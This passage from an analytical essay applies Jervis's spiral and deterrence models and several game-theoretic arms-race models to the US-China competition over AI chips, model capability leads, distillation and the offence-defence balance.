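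The first condition is whether the rival is an aggressor and knows it. Van Evera made his exception for aggressors like Wilhelm II's Germany because he thought these "neurotic" states forget each act of aggression as soon as they commit it. Chinese leaders have an account of recent history in which China is not the aggressor. Foreign Affairs' *The Case for a Grand Bargain Between America and China*, which Fudan University in Shanghai hosts on its website, dates the breakdown in relations to the first Trump administration, when Washington replaced engagement with competition. A Chinese leader who believed this would probably see looser American chip controls as the correction of a mistake, not as a sign of fear. But this condition only helps to predict how the rival will see a concession, and a state that sincerely believes it is acting in self-defence can still use better chips to build better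 weapons.

The next condition is whether the rival's claims are legitimate, both in its own eyes and in others'. Giving way to an illegitimate claim sets a wider precedent, so the rival infers more weakness from it. The effect of conceding to a trailing AI power therefore depends on the particular demand. Chinese firms could buy the most advanced American AI chips until the United States began restricting sales in 2022, so if China asked to buy them again, it would be asking to restore an ordinary trade. If China instead demanded the same chips under threat of a blockade of Taiwan, conceding would teach its leaders that threats against Taiwan produce results.

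The third condition is strength. A concession has to look voluntary, so a leading state that wants to conciliate should do so while it is well ahead. A lead in AI models alone is not enough, because a rival that trails in AI may be strong in other ways. China has nuclear weapons and an enormous manufacturing industry, and it dominates the processing of rare-earth minerals. If the United States eased its chip controls just after China had threatened to withhold those minerals, Chinese leaders could reasonably conclude that the threat had worked, however far ahead American models were.

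Finally, Van Evera asked whether the resources at stake are cumulative, meaning that they add to the rival's power to take more. Advanced chips are cumulative because a state can use them to train better models, then use those models to speed up its research on the next ones. A crisis hotline adds nothing to either side's power, and a promise not to sabotage data centres adds only a little. Methods for keeping AI systems under control fall between chips and these agreements, since some also make the systems more useful.

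More power does not always widen a rival's aims. Writing about Iran and North Korea, Jervis pointed out that a state might seek nuclear weapons to help it expand, then find that they do not help, or that it must be more careful because it has become a target.

A large AI lead makes a state's concessions look less like fear, but conceding chips shrinks that lead. A leading state that wants to reassure a rival should therefore start with concessions that do not add to the rival's power, unless it is confident that the rival only wants security.

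### Choosing without knowing the rival's type

Governments usually have to choose a policy before they know what the rival wants. The simple calculation below uses invented numbers to show that the choice depends on how likely each motive is and how much harm each of the two possible mistakes would do.

Let q be the chance that the rival is a security seeker. Being firm with a security seeker costs S, because it frightens a state that meant no harm. Conciliating an expansionist state costs E, because it encourages the state to demand or take more. Suppose that the right policy costs nothing in either case. The expected cost of firmness is then q × S, and the expected cost of conciliation is (1 − q) × E. Firmness is the better bet when

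q × S < (1 − q) × E, which is the same as q < E/(E + S).

Suppose the loss from conciliating an expansionist rival (E) is 100 and the loss from being firm with a security seeker (S) is 40. A government should then conciliate only if it thinks the probability that its rival is a security seeker is above 100/140, or about 0.71. At 60 per cent it should be firm, because the expected loss is 24 from firmness and 40 from conciliation. At 80 per cent it should conciliate, because the expected loss is 32 from firmness and 20 from conciliation.

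The threshold moves a long way when S or E includes a small chance of disaster:

| What the costs include | S | E | Firmness is the better bet when q is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmness towards a security seeker only wastes some money | 5 | 100 | 0.95 |
| The starting example | 40 | 100 | 0.71 |
| Firmness towards a security seeker also adds a 10% chance of a war that costs 1,000 | 140 | 100 | 0.42 |
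| Conciliating an expansionist state adds the same chance of war | 140 | 200 | 0.59 |
| Firmness towards a security seeker starts a reckless AI race, with a 5% chance of an accident that costs 5,000 | 290 | 100 | 0.26 |

The top row reflects Richard Perle's argument that an unnecessary build-up only wastes money. If he is right, a government should be firm even if it is nine-tenths sure that the rival is peaceful. In the bottom row, where fear leads both states to skip safety testing, a government should conciliate even if it thinks the rival is probably expansionist. People who agree about a rival's intentions can therefore want opposite policies because they disagree about how bad an AI race would be. Jervis's view that supporters of the two models disagree largely about intentions may fit AI less well than it fitted the Cold War.

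The estimate of q is much less reliable than the formula suggests. Jervis noted that a single case cannot prove a probability wrong. If a statesman judges a country to be probably aggressive and it turns out not to be, his estimate may still have been reasonable. Churchill happened to be right about Hitler, but Jervis thought he had been no more open-minded than Neville Chamberlain, because both men fitted new evidence into what they already believed.

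A common response to this uncertainty is to assume the worst, which amounts to setting q at zero. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, Glaser objected that this is illogical, because a lack of information is no reason to lower the estimate, and that it leads to policies that are too provocative. Jervis distrusted a related argument, that firmness can lead to war only if the rival wanted war anyway. He thought it was true of Hitler, but he was wary of it because advocates of belligerent policies had used it so often.

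The calculation also assumes that firmness towards an expansionist state does no harm. If the state is insecure as well, firmness will provoke some counter-arming or raise the risk of a preventive attack. Suppose this harm is 50. With E at 100 and S at 40, the threshold falls from 0.71 to 50/90, or about 0.56. The calculation also treats the decision as final, although in practice a government can watch how the rival responds and change course. It leaves out how each side's arming depends on what it expects the other to do, which takes a formal game to work out.

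The largest omission is that governments can mix firmness with reassurance. Suppose a mixed policy leads to a loss of 15 if the rival is a security seeker and 30 if it is expansionist. A government that knows which rival it faces always has a better option, but the mixed policy beats both of the others when q is between about 0.55 and 0.82. Glaser noticed that a government that is sure its rival is both greedy and insecure may choose the same policy as one that cannot tell whether its rival is greedy or insecure.

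Glaser (2015), in *A U.S.-China Grand Bargain?*, proposed that the United States make a large concession, ending its commitment to defend Taiwan, and demand in return that China peacefully settle its disputes in the South China and East China seas. A policy brief based on the article, International Security's *Time for a U.S.-China Grand Bargain*, argued that the commitment adds to Chinese concerns about American motives, and that Munich has unfairly discredited such accommodation. A critic in The Diplomat (2015) answered that the idea had made more sense before about 2008 and that China's ambitions had since grown, which in the terms used here amounts to saying that q had fallen.

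AI has since made this a larger concession. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, so a China that gained control of the island might gain a very important cumulative resource, if the factories survived. The offer would also be a poor test of Chinese intentions. A refusal would suggest that China wanted more than Taiwan, but an acceptance would prove little, because an expansionist China would also welcome the end of the American commitment.

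## When pushing ahead makes a rival hold back: a game with numbers

A rival decides how hard to push partly by guessing what the leader will do, while the leader is guessing about the rival. Game theory is the mathematics of choices like these, which depend on other people's choices.

Two states' actions are strategic complements if a push by one gives the other more reason to push, and strategic substitutes if it gives the other less. In Rousseau's stag hunt the actions are complements, because a hunter who expects the others to leave their posts has more reason to leave his own. In chicken they are substitutes, because a driver who is sure that the other will not swerve does better by swerving. In *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, Baliga and Sjöström (2009) treat the stag hunt as a formal version of Jervis's spiral model and chicken as a model of deterrence, and fit both into one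 small game.

### Four rivals in one game

Two states each choose whether to push ahead or hold back. In AI, pushing might mean a crash programme to acquire chips and build data centres. The trailing state gains h from pushing, whatever the leader does, and h is negative if the programme costs more than it brings in. If the leader pushes, the trailing state also loses c if it has pushed too, or d if it has held back.

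| Payoff to the trailing state | Leader pushes | Leader holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Trailing state pushes | h − c | h |
| Trailing state holds back | −d | 0 |

Suppose the trailing state thinks that the leader will push with probability p. On average, pushing then brings it h − pc and holding back brings it −pd. Its net gain from pushing is the difference:

h + p(d − c)

A firmer leader is one with a higher p. Firmness makes the trailing state more eager to push if d is larger than c, meaning that falling behind is worse than a head-on race, and less eager if c is larger than d.

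Take a trailing state with h = −2, d = 10 and c = 4. It would lose 2 by pushing against a leader sure to hold back, so it does not want to race for its own sake. But its net gain from pushing is −2 + 6p, which is positive once p passes 1/3. This is the frightened rival of the spiral model. Now take a state with h = 3, d = 4 and c = 10. Its net gain is 3 − 6p, which is positive only while p is below 1/2. This state would exploit a passive leader but give way to a determined one, as in the deterrence model. Baliga and Sjöström call it an opportunist.

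The next table gives the net gain from pushing for these two states and for two others:

| Trailing state | h | d | c | p = 0 | p = 0.25 | p = 0.75 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frightened | −2 | 10 | 4 | −2 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Opportunist | 3 | 4 | 10 | 3 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −3 |
| Always pushes | 3 | 10 | 4 | 3 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 9 |
| Never pushes | −8 | 10 | 4 | −8 | −6.5 | −3.5 | −2 |

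If the leader's chance of pushing rises from one in four to three in four, the frightened state starts to push and the opportunist stops. The other two rivals behave the same way whatever the leader does. A government facing one of those two could easily credit its own policy for the rival's restraint, or blame it for the rival's build-up, when the policy had no effect.

In this game, the rival's choice depends only partly on its intentions, which Jervis put at the centre of the dispute. The state that always pushes has the same h as the opportunist, and differs only in that it would suffer more from falling behind than from racing. It resembles Glaser's insecure expansionist state. The leader cannot deter it by pushing harder, but could change its choice by altering the other two numbers, for example by lowering d with a believable promise not to exploit a lead.

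### How a few hawks frighten everyone else

In practice, neither state can see the other's h. Suppose d = 10 and c = 4 for both, and each knows only that the other's h lies between −8 and 2, with all values equally likely. A fifth of the possible states have an h above zero and push whatever they expect the other to do. That makes p at least 0.2, so any state with an h above −1.2 pushes too. Now 32 per cent push, so states with an h above −1.92 push as well, and so on. The process settles at 50 per cent, with three in ten possible states pushing only because they fear the other will.

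Baliga and Sjöström proved that a game like this has a single outcome if the two sides are uncertain enough about each other. Without the hawks, h would run only from −8 to zero, and nobody would push.

If the two losses are swapped, so that d = 4 and c = 10, and h ranges from −2 to 8, four-fifths of the possible states would push against an opponent that was sure to hold back. The risk that both states push reduces that share to half.

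Now suppose the leader is certain to push and the trailing state knows it. The chance that the trailing state pushes too rises from 50 to 80 per cent if falling behind is the greater loss, but drops to 20 per cent if a collision is.

### What AI does to the numbers

AI can speed up economic growth, improve medicine and bring prestige regardless of what a rival does, so h is probably higher than it was for battleships, which had few uses except against other navies. If h is above zero and falling behind is worse than racing, the trailing state will push whatever the leader does, so its AI spending is poor evidence for either model.

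A winner-takes-all prize raises d. If the first state with sufficiently advanced AI gained a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones, a state that held back could lose its independence. But racing only helps if the trailing state has some chance of catching up. Let L be the loss from coming second, w the chance that a trailing state avoids it by pushing, and K the extra cost of racing against a leader that is also racing. Then d is L, c is K + (1 − w)L, and

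d − c = wL − K.

Suppose L is 20 and K is 4. If the trailing state has an even chance of catching up, d − c is 6 and the leader's firmness provokes it. If it has a one-in-ten chance, d − c is −2 and firmness discourages it. The prize is the same in both cases, so a wide enough lead could turn a stag hunt into a game of chicken even if the stakes were enormous.

A shared risk of losing control of AI raises c, but only the extra risk from two states hurrying at once changes d − c. Even if the leader raced alone, its systems might escape control and harm the trailing state, so that danger belongs in d as well. Suppose a second racer adds five percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would lower the trailing state's payoff by 200. That adds 10 to c and lowers d − c from 6 to −4. The frightened state, with its h of −2, would then never push.

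This works only if the rival believes in the risk, and it may fail even then. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

There is a little experimental evidence on this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option was faster and brought a larger immediate reward, but it built up a risk to the player who chose it, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The researchers had planned in advance to test whether the size of the risk mattered, and the data did not support the difference they tested for. They attribute unsafe choices to early momentum, the opponent's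 behaviour and fear of falling behind. Each player bore the risk alone, so the experiment did not test a danger that both sides share, and governments may behave differently from volunteers in a game. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that a higher c will restrain a rival as reliably as the formula implies.

### When war is cheap and moving first pays

The 2009 game takes d and c as given. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (2020), an article by Baliga and Sjöström, derives the payoffs from a dispute over territory to answer Jervis's question about when each model applies. Each state can make an irrevocable move to seize more land. If only one moves, the other concedes or fights, and if both move, they fight. The game has complements if the losses from fighting are small and the first mover has a large advantage. Otherwise it has substitutes.

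If a war would be disastrous, each side cares most about avoiding a collision. The war need not be very destructive for this to hold. Suppose two equally matched states each value half of the territory at 71 per cent of what the whole is worth to them. The game then has substitutes whenever a war would do them damage worth more than about 21 per cent of that total.

The first-mover advantage is less straightforward because it has two effects. It makes holding back against an aggressive rival worse, and it makes moving against a passive rival more rewarding. Baliga and Sjöström assume that a state minds losing land more than it would enjoy gaining the same amount. Fear of loss therefore outweighs the temptation to gain, and each side's fear increases the other's. They point out that the result reverses if the states see the territory as more or less indivisible, perhaps for reasons of national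 prestige. Taiwan may be closer to that case, since it is hard to imagine Beijing settling for part of it.

A lead in military AI could change which game the two states are playing. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of a powerful missile defence, which can turn a game of substitutes into one of complements if its main effect is to make war much less damaging. Looking weak is dangerous in a game of substitutes, but confidence-building diplomacy can improve cooperation in a game of complements. A leading state that had learned from decades of nuclear stand-off that firmness works might stay just as firm after its new defences had made its rival more likely to respond aggressively.

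They also studied a rising power that begins with less land and less military strength than its opponent. As it grows stronger, it becomes more willing to challenge the status quo, and the established power becomes less willing to fight over it. If the established power is much stronger at first, or if the division of territory matches the balance of strength, a small gain in the rising power's strength makes conflict more likely. Once the rising power is strong enough, further gains make conflict less likely because the other side gives way. So when a trailing state is catching up in military AI, conflict might be most likely when it has closed only part of the gap.

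In this game, a state that holds back can always avoid war by conceding. Baliga and Sjöström note that the result could differ if states feared a surprise attack that led straight to war. A high cost of war and a large first-mover advantage might then make the states' actions complements. China would have such a fear if it believed American AI could help destroy its nuclear forces without warning, and this could feed a spiral even though a nuclear war would ruin both countries.

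### What a build-up reveals

A state can also learn about its rival from the rival's actions. The political scientist Andrew Kydd included this learning in a formal version of the spiral model in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997). Each state is either greedy or a security seeker, and it either trusts its opponent or fears it. It decides whether to build weapons, and the opponent draws conclusions from that choice. Kydd found that a build-up increases fear even when both states reason without bias.

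An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 30 per cent chance that the United States is greedy. They expect it to build up if it is greedy, or if it is peaceful but fears China, and to hold back if it is peaceful and trusts China. If they think a peaceful United States has a 50 per cent chance of fearing China, an American build-up raises their estimate of greed from 30 to 46 per cent. If they put that chance at only 10 per cent, the same build-up raises their estimate of greed to 81 per cent.

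Officials who are confident that their own country frightens nobody will therefore see a rival's weapons as a sign of hostile intent. Acheson reasoned this way about China in 1950. Jervis explained such mistakes largely by psychology, but in this game the officials update their beliefs correctly from a mistaken starting belief.

Restraint is informative for the same reason. Kydd concluded that weak states, and states that would lose a lot from arms races and war, are especially likely to show peaceful intentions by not building. This is compatible with Van Evera's advice to conciliate from a position of strength, which is about how a rival interprets a concession rather than who is likely to make one. A state with a large AI lead may be the least inclined to show restraint, though its restraint may also look the most voluntary.

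The gesture must also carry some risk. In a note to the article, Kydd points out that even an aggressive state would make a concession with no military value, so making one would prove nothing. A concession that gave up too much would be unwise. A crisis hotline reveals little about intentions because it is safe to offer. Chinese leaders would learn more about American intentions if the United States left a large cluster of AI chips idle and let foreign inspectors confirm it.

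Kydd thought that tragic spirals, in which security seekers end up fighting each other, were probably a small share of conflicts, especially as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, argue that this need not be true when two states deal with each other repeatedly and sometimes misread each other's actions. If one state mistakes a harmless exercise for a hostile act and retaliates, the other, unaware of the mistake, sees unprovoked aggression and responds in kind. A single error can start a long or even permanent conflict, and the chance of conflict can remain substantial even when errors are very rare.

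Kydd later formalized the deterrence model in the same way. In *Arms races and arms control* (2000), states race when they have a conflict of interest and at least one of them might be unable to sustain higher military spending. They find out by racing which of them can keep going longer. Arms control is hard to achieve then, presumably because a state that hopes to outlast its rival has little reason to stop early.

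Chinese leaders could therefore conclude from American spending on AI that the United States is more hostile than they had thought, or that it can afford a race that China cannot. They might well conclude both, and then slow their own programme while trusting the United States less.

### When the trailing side gives up

Economists have long studied how a lead affects effort in patent races between firms. Suppose a patent is worth 100 and the research costs each firm 30. Two evenly matched firms each have a 50 per cent chance of winning, so entering the race is worth 20 on average. A firm so far behind that its chance is only 20 per cent would lose 10 on average, so it does better to drop out. This discouragement effect is weaker if one discovery could carry the trailing firm past the leader.

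In a race to build dangerous technology, the winner's mistakes can also harm the losers. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states that each choose how much performance to give up for safety. Better performance raises a state's chance of winning, and more safety lowers the chance that the winner's technology causes a disaster for both. If the states can see each other's capabilities, they compete less when the gap is wide and give up safety for performance when it is narrow.

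In the extreme case, the state with better performance always wins. The leader's level of safety then equals the gap in capability divided by enmity, which is how much a state loses when its rival wins safely. Safety ranges from 0 to 1, so it stays at 1 once the gap is as large as the enmity. With enmity at 0.9, the chance of disaster is 90 per cent at a gap of 0.09, 50 per cent at a gap of 0.45, and zero at a gap of 0.9 or more. The trailing state puts very little into safety whatever the gap. A wide lead makes this race safer because the leader has enough spare capability to take care and still win.

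A lead can make a rival hold back only if both sides know about it. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities makes the race safer than secrecy does, except when a small advantage is nearly certain to decide it. In their account of the early missile race, Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping that the United States would give up. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built faster. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the boast might have worked if the Soviet Union had backed it up in public. But the United States had the larger economy and may simply have expected to catch up, in which case proof of a Soviet lead might have made it build even faster.

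A gap can also be more dangerous than a tie. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If they are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state waits unless it catches up. If they are highly hostile and the trailing state is fairly close behind, it uses the technology before learning to do so safely, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. China is a capable rival, so if relations were bad enough, an American lead too small to make China give up could be more dangerous than no lead.

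The size of the gap can also affect whether agreements work. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two states that can race or pause, notes that a frontrunner may be able to pause from a position of strength, while the laggard is tempted to cut corners to catch up. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager analyse a bargain in which the trailing state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They find that when the rewards of being first are high, the bargain prevents a race only if the gap is neither very small nor very large.

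The discouragement effect depends heavily on what happens to the loser, because a firm that drops out of a patent race can make something else, while a state that drops out of an arms race may be conquered. Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, models states that build weapons in successive periods, keep what they have built, and can attack at any time. When the states are patient or weapons are cheap, and one state is slightly ahead, the state behind almost certainly builds and the state ahead almost certainly does not, so the balance tends to return towards equality. The level at which they stop building depends on how large an advantage an attacker needs. Two equal states stop at three units each if an attacker needs 1.5 times the defender's forces, and at eleven each if it needs only 1.1 times.

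Which of these results applies to AI depends on what Chinese leaders think they would lose by coming second. If they expect American firms to take most of the profits from AI, a large lead could discourage them much as it discourages a firm. If they expect the United States to use AI to dominate China, they have a reason to keep going even when their chances are poor.

### What the games leave out

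In the basic game, each state can only push or hold back, whereas a real government can choose something in between, such as raising its AI budget by a tenth. A trailing state that cannot win the race can only hold back in the game, but in reality it might consider a preventive attack.

Like Jervis's models, the game treats each state as a single decision-maker. This fits the United States badly, since private companies build most American frontier AI and compete with one another for customers. They would probably keep pushing ahead even if the government wanted to slow down. Chinese leaders may therefore put p close to 1, and a promise of restraint from the White House might not lower it much.

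Several of these models also assume that each side can see how far ahead the other is. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) drops this assumption for AI companies, whose internal systems may be well ahead of the ones they have released. The longer new capabilities stay hidden, the larger the lead a company can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to break an agreement to slow down. Governments that tried to pace their AI programmes would face the same temptation if they could not see inside each other's laboratories.

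## What an AI lead is and what a rival can see of it

Governments in Jervis's examples could usually see the strength they were reacting to. They could count battleships, and they knew when another state had refused to give way. An AI lead is much harder to see. It may belong mostly to private companies and last only months, and the rival may not know how large it is.

### Having a lead and acting on it

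A state can lead in AI without any decision by its government. Chinese leaders can learn something about American capability from the success of American companies, but very little about American intentions.

A government may also announce that it means to stay ahead. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, an Oxford master's thesis, mentions the "Third Offset" strategy of about 2014, in which the United States set out to widen its technological lead to counter the growing forces of Russia and China. Such announcements are easy to make, but insisting on a particular margin can alarm a rival more than the margin itself. At the London naval conference of 1930, the United States wanted Japan to have 60 per cent as many heavy cruisers as it had, and Japan wanted 70. Jervis quotes a Japanese spokesman who said that the difference made an American attack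 possible, and that if the Americans insisted on it, people in Japan would think they were trying to keep that possibility open.

A state can go further and deny a rival the means to catch up. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. American officials said the target was China's military, and Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen denied that the controls were meant to stifle its economy. Kot also quotes an industry expert who would have called such rules an act of war five years earlier. The controls cost American firms sales, so they are good evidence that Washington cares about the gap. They are weaker evidence of why it cares, because it might have imposed them either out of fear of Chinese weapons or to keep China poor.

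A bid for a monopoly is the most threatening of these policies. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, according to one of the 43 works that Hatz (2025) reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. Chinese leaders could object to an American monopoly on advanced AI for the same reason, even if they trusted the current president.

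"Keeping the lead" can mean any of these. If China reacts to export controls, that doesn't show that better American models alone would have provoked it.

### Four kinds of lead

A state leads in model capability when it has the models that do best on difficult tasks. Testers measure the lead as a difference in scores, or as the number of months the trailing state takes to match what the leader had. The research group Epoch AI found that American developers made every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. The United States can keep this kind of lead for years even though China matches each advance within months.

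A lead in chips and computing power probably lasts longer, because chip factories take years to build. Analysts measure it by counting chips, calculations or money. In 2025 the American company Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). That comparison covers only three companies, but *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, also describes China's deficit in computing power as large and growing. Chinese developers reduce this deficit by smuggling chips and renting foreign hardware remotely, which makes the gap harder to measure.

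A lead in military use means that a state's armed forces get more out of AI than its rivals' do. The Pentagon, for example, wants to connect the sensors of all its services in one network, with AI picking out targets and recommending weapons. Exercises can show how quickly such a system works, but there is no public estimate of the gap between militaries comparable to those of the gap between models. The state with the best models does not necessarily have the best-equipped army. Kot cites Jeffrey Ding's finding that spreading a general-purpose technology widely adds more to national power in the long run than having the most advanced version. A military lead could outlast several generations of models, or it could disappear after a rival watches one war and copies what it sees.

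Finally, a state may lead in automated AI research, in which AI systems do part of the work of improving AI. A company can measure this by the share of research tasks its systems finish without help, or by how much faster its models improve. How long this kind of lead will last is the most uncertain of all. It could grow if faster research produces better research systems, but it could also disappear quickly if the trailing state copies the results.

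### The gap in late 2026

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. CAISI gave each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and modelled the chance of success as σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. On CAISI's ability scale, every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about twelve times the odds of solving a given task. It would solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 had an even chance of solving.

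DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, it was only two months behind. *How far behind are open models?* also found that the gap depended on the test. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were eight to ten months behind closed models on private tests and four to six months behind on public ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, which probably explains part of the difference.

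Percentages can make the gap look smaller still. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3 per cent in October. Scores bunch together once a test becomes easy. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 was three points behind GPT-5.5 on a mathematics exam on which GPT-5.5 got full marks, and 34 points behind at translating software from one programming language to another.

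Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page give separate estimates for cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. The leading open-weight models in both are Chinese.

| Date (2026) | Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 and the US frontier | About 8 months |
| May | Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models | 4 months |
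| July | AISI | GLM-5.2 and the closed frontier, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| October | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 and the closed frontier, cyber | 6 to 7 months |

In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a gap of up to nine months. A fair estimate for released models is therefore four to nine months, depending on the test.

People disagree even about whether the gap is growing or shrinking. *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) quotes Samm Sacks, an American specialist on China, calling it "narrow and fragile". But Egypt Independent reported that Tang Jie, who founded the Chinese developer Z.ai, said it "may be widening". Chinese leaders can thus read in a state newspaper that the gap has almost closed while hearing from one of their best developers that it may be growing.

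### Distillation, theft and open publication

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The researcher Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that it helps Chinese labs improve their models despite their shortage of computing power. Distillation narrows the lead in released models, because anyone with access to a model can collect its answers. It is less useful for overtaking the leader, since the copying lab needs a better model to copy and gains no chips from the process.

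The two countries describe distillation very differently. CNAS calls it a Chinese campaign to extract American capabilities. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls it a widely accepted industry technique that American labs have begun to describe as theft and a security threat. So Washington regards a crackdown as protecting property, but Beijing may see it as another attempt to hold China back.

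A company can prevent distillation by keeping its best model to itself, but then the rival cannot see how good the model is, so the leader may have to choose between protecting its lead and showing it.

A rival that stole a model's weights, the numbers that store what the model learned in training, would have the whole model at once, though it would still need chips to run it widely. Secrecy has a poor record. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord's account of how Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's security. Ord expects key ideas about AI would leak at a similar rate even if laboratories were as well guarded as Los Alamos.

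Chinese developers give away many of their best models, so Americans can study them closely. CAISI, for example, ran DeepSeek V4 on rented chips. Chinese researchers have no such access to the closed American models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* relays a Reuters report that Chinese authorities have discussed restricting foreign access to advanced models. If they did, the United States would know less about how close China was to catching up.

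### Attack, defence and Jervis's four worlds

In his 1978 article, Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two variables. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to take another state's territory or to hold one's own. The second is whether an observer can tell offensive weapons and policies from defensive ones.

The advantage of defence affects arms races and crises differently. Suppose one state adds $100 million of forces, and its rival needs only $60 million to feel as safe as before. If each later reply is also 60% of the one before, the race adds $250 million in total and dies out. If each reply had to be larger than the last, the race would not die out. In a crisis, what matters is whether striking first gives an advantage. European leaders before 1914 thought it did, but they were wrong, because trenches and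 machine guns favoured the defender.

Nuclear weapons complicate the definitions. No defence can stop a large nuclear attack, but the victim can destroy the attacker in return, and Jervis treated this as equivalent to an advantage for defence. By this reasoning, a missile on a hidden submarine is defensive because it is useful mainly for retaliation, while a shield over cities is offensive because it would let a state attack without being hurt in return.

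The two variables produce four worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Observers cannot tell attack from defence | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states must act like aggressors. Europe before 1914 came close. | A security dilemma, but states may all be fairly safe. Most of history resembles this. |
| Observers can tell attack from defence | No security dilemma, but aggression can succeed. Peaceful states get warning. | Doubly stable: peaceful states need no offensive weapons, and aggressors reveal themselves. |

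AI does not belong in any one of them, because its uses differ so much.

Cyber operations are the strongest evidence for the doubly dangerous world. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. A model that finds flaws can help people repair software or break into it. Defenders have the same tools, however. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Hugging Face's chief executive thinks that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic answered that a hospital cannot change tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang does.

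The overall relationship between the United States and China fits better in the world where defence has the advantage but observers cannot tell offensive from defensive capabilities. As long as both can retaliate with nuclear weapons, better models will not let either conquer the other. This would no longer hold if AI could help disarm a nuclear rival, and experts disagree about whether it could.

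AI that helps find missile submarines might belong in Jervis's world where attack has the advantage and offensive weapons can be told apart from defensive ones. His example of that world was one in which such submarines had become easy to find. A state could show restraint by not developing the technology. But navies also hunt ordinary submarines to protect shipping, and a rival might not believe that the software was only for that purpose.

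The fewest AI systems fit Jervis's doubly stable world, in which defence has the advantage and can be told apart from offence. Jervis counted warning systems as purely defensive, so AI that only detects incoming attacks would qualify. Air defence is harder to count as purely defensive, because Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973 depended on air defences that covered the battlefield.

### Telling civilian AI from military AI

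Weapons have long been hard to classify as offensive or defensive. At the disarmament talks between the world wars, the Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga joked that whether a weapon was offensive depended on which end of it you were looking at. The British foreign secretary, John Simon, replied that some weapons were clearly offensive and others clearly defensive, even if nobody could draw a precise line between them. Frontier AI has fewer clear cases, because the same model can write advertisements and plan air strikes.

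An observer may therefore look instead at the country that has the technology. Kot argues that "dual-use distinguishability", or how easily outsiders can tell civilian from military uses, depends on how far a state controls private firms and how closely its civilian and military industries are connected. From the 1990s, American policy let China buy dual-use goods for civilian purposes but not for significant military ones. As Xi Jinping tied companies more closely to the state and the army, American officials found the two harder to tell apart. They moved from restricting particular buyers to restricting the whole country's access to advanced technology.

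The sequence fits Kot's argument, but American officials might have grown more afraid of China for other reasons and then started to see military uses everywhere. Kot concedes that a single case limits how far the theory extends, and that the theory may draw too sharp a contrast between American markets and Chinese state capitalism. American AI companies also sell to the Pentagon, and a Chinese official could apply the same test to them.

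Even a rival that knew a programme's purpose might not know its size. Satellites can photograph a data centre but not the work inside it. Jervis noted that a railway alarmed other states more if it had no commercial value, since only an army would want it. Data centres have obvious commercial value, so building one reveals little about military plans. When programmes are privately owned, even the government may not know exactly what its companies have built. Public comparisons leave out unreleased models, and a high score in mathematics is poor evidence of a military ability such as finding submarines.

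### Is it an arms race?

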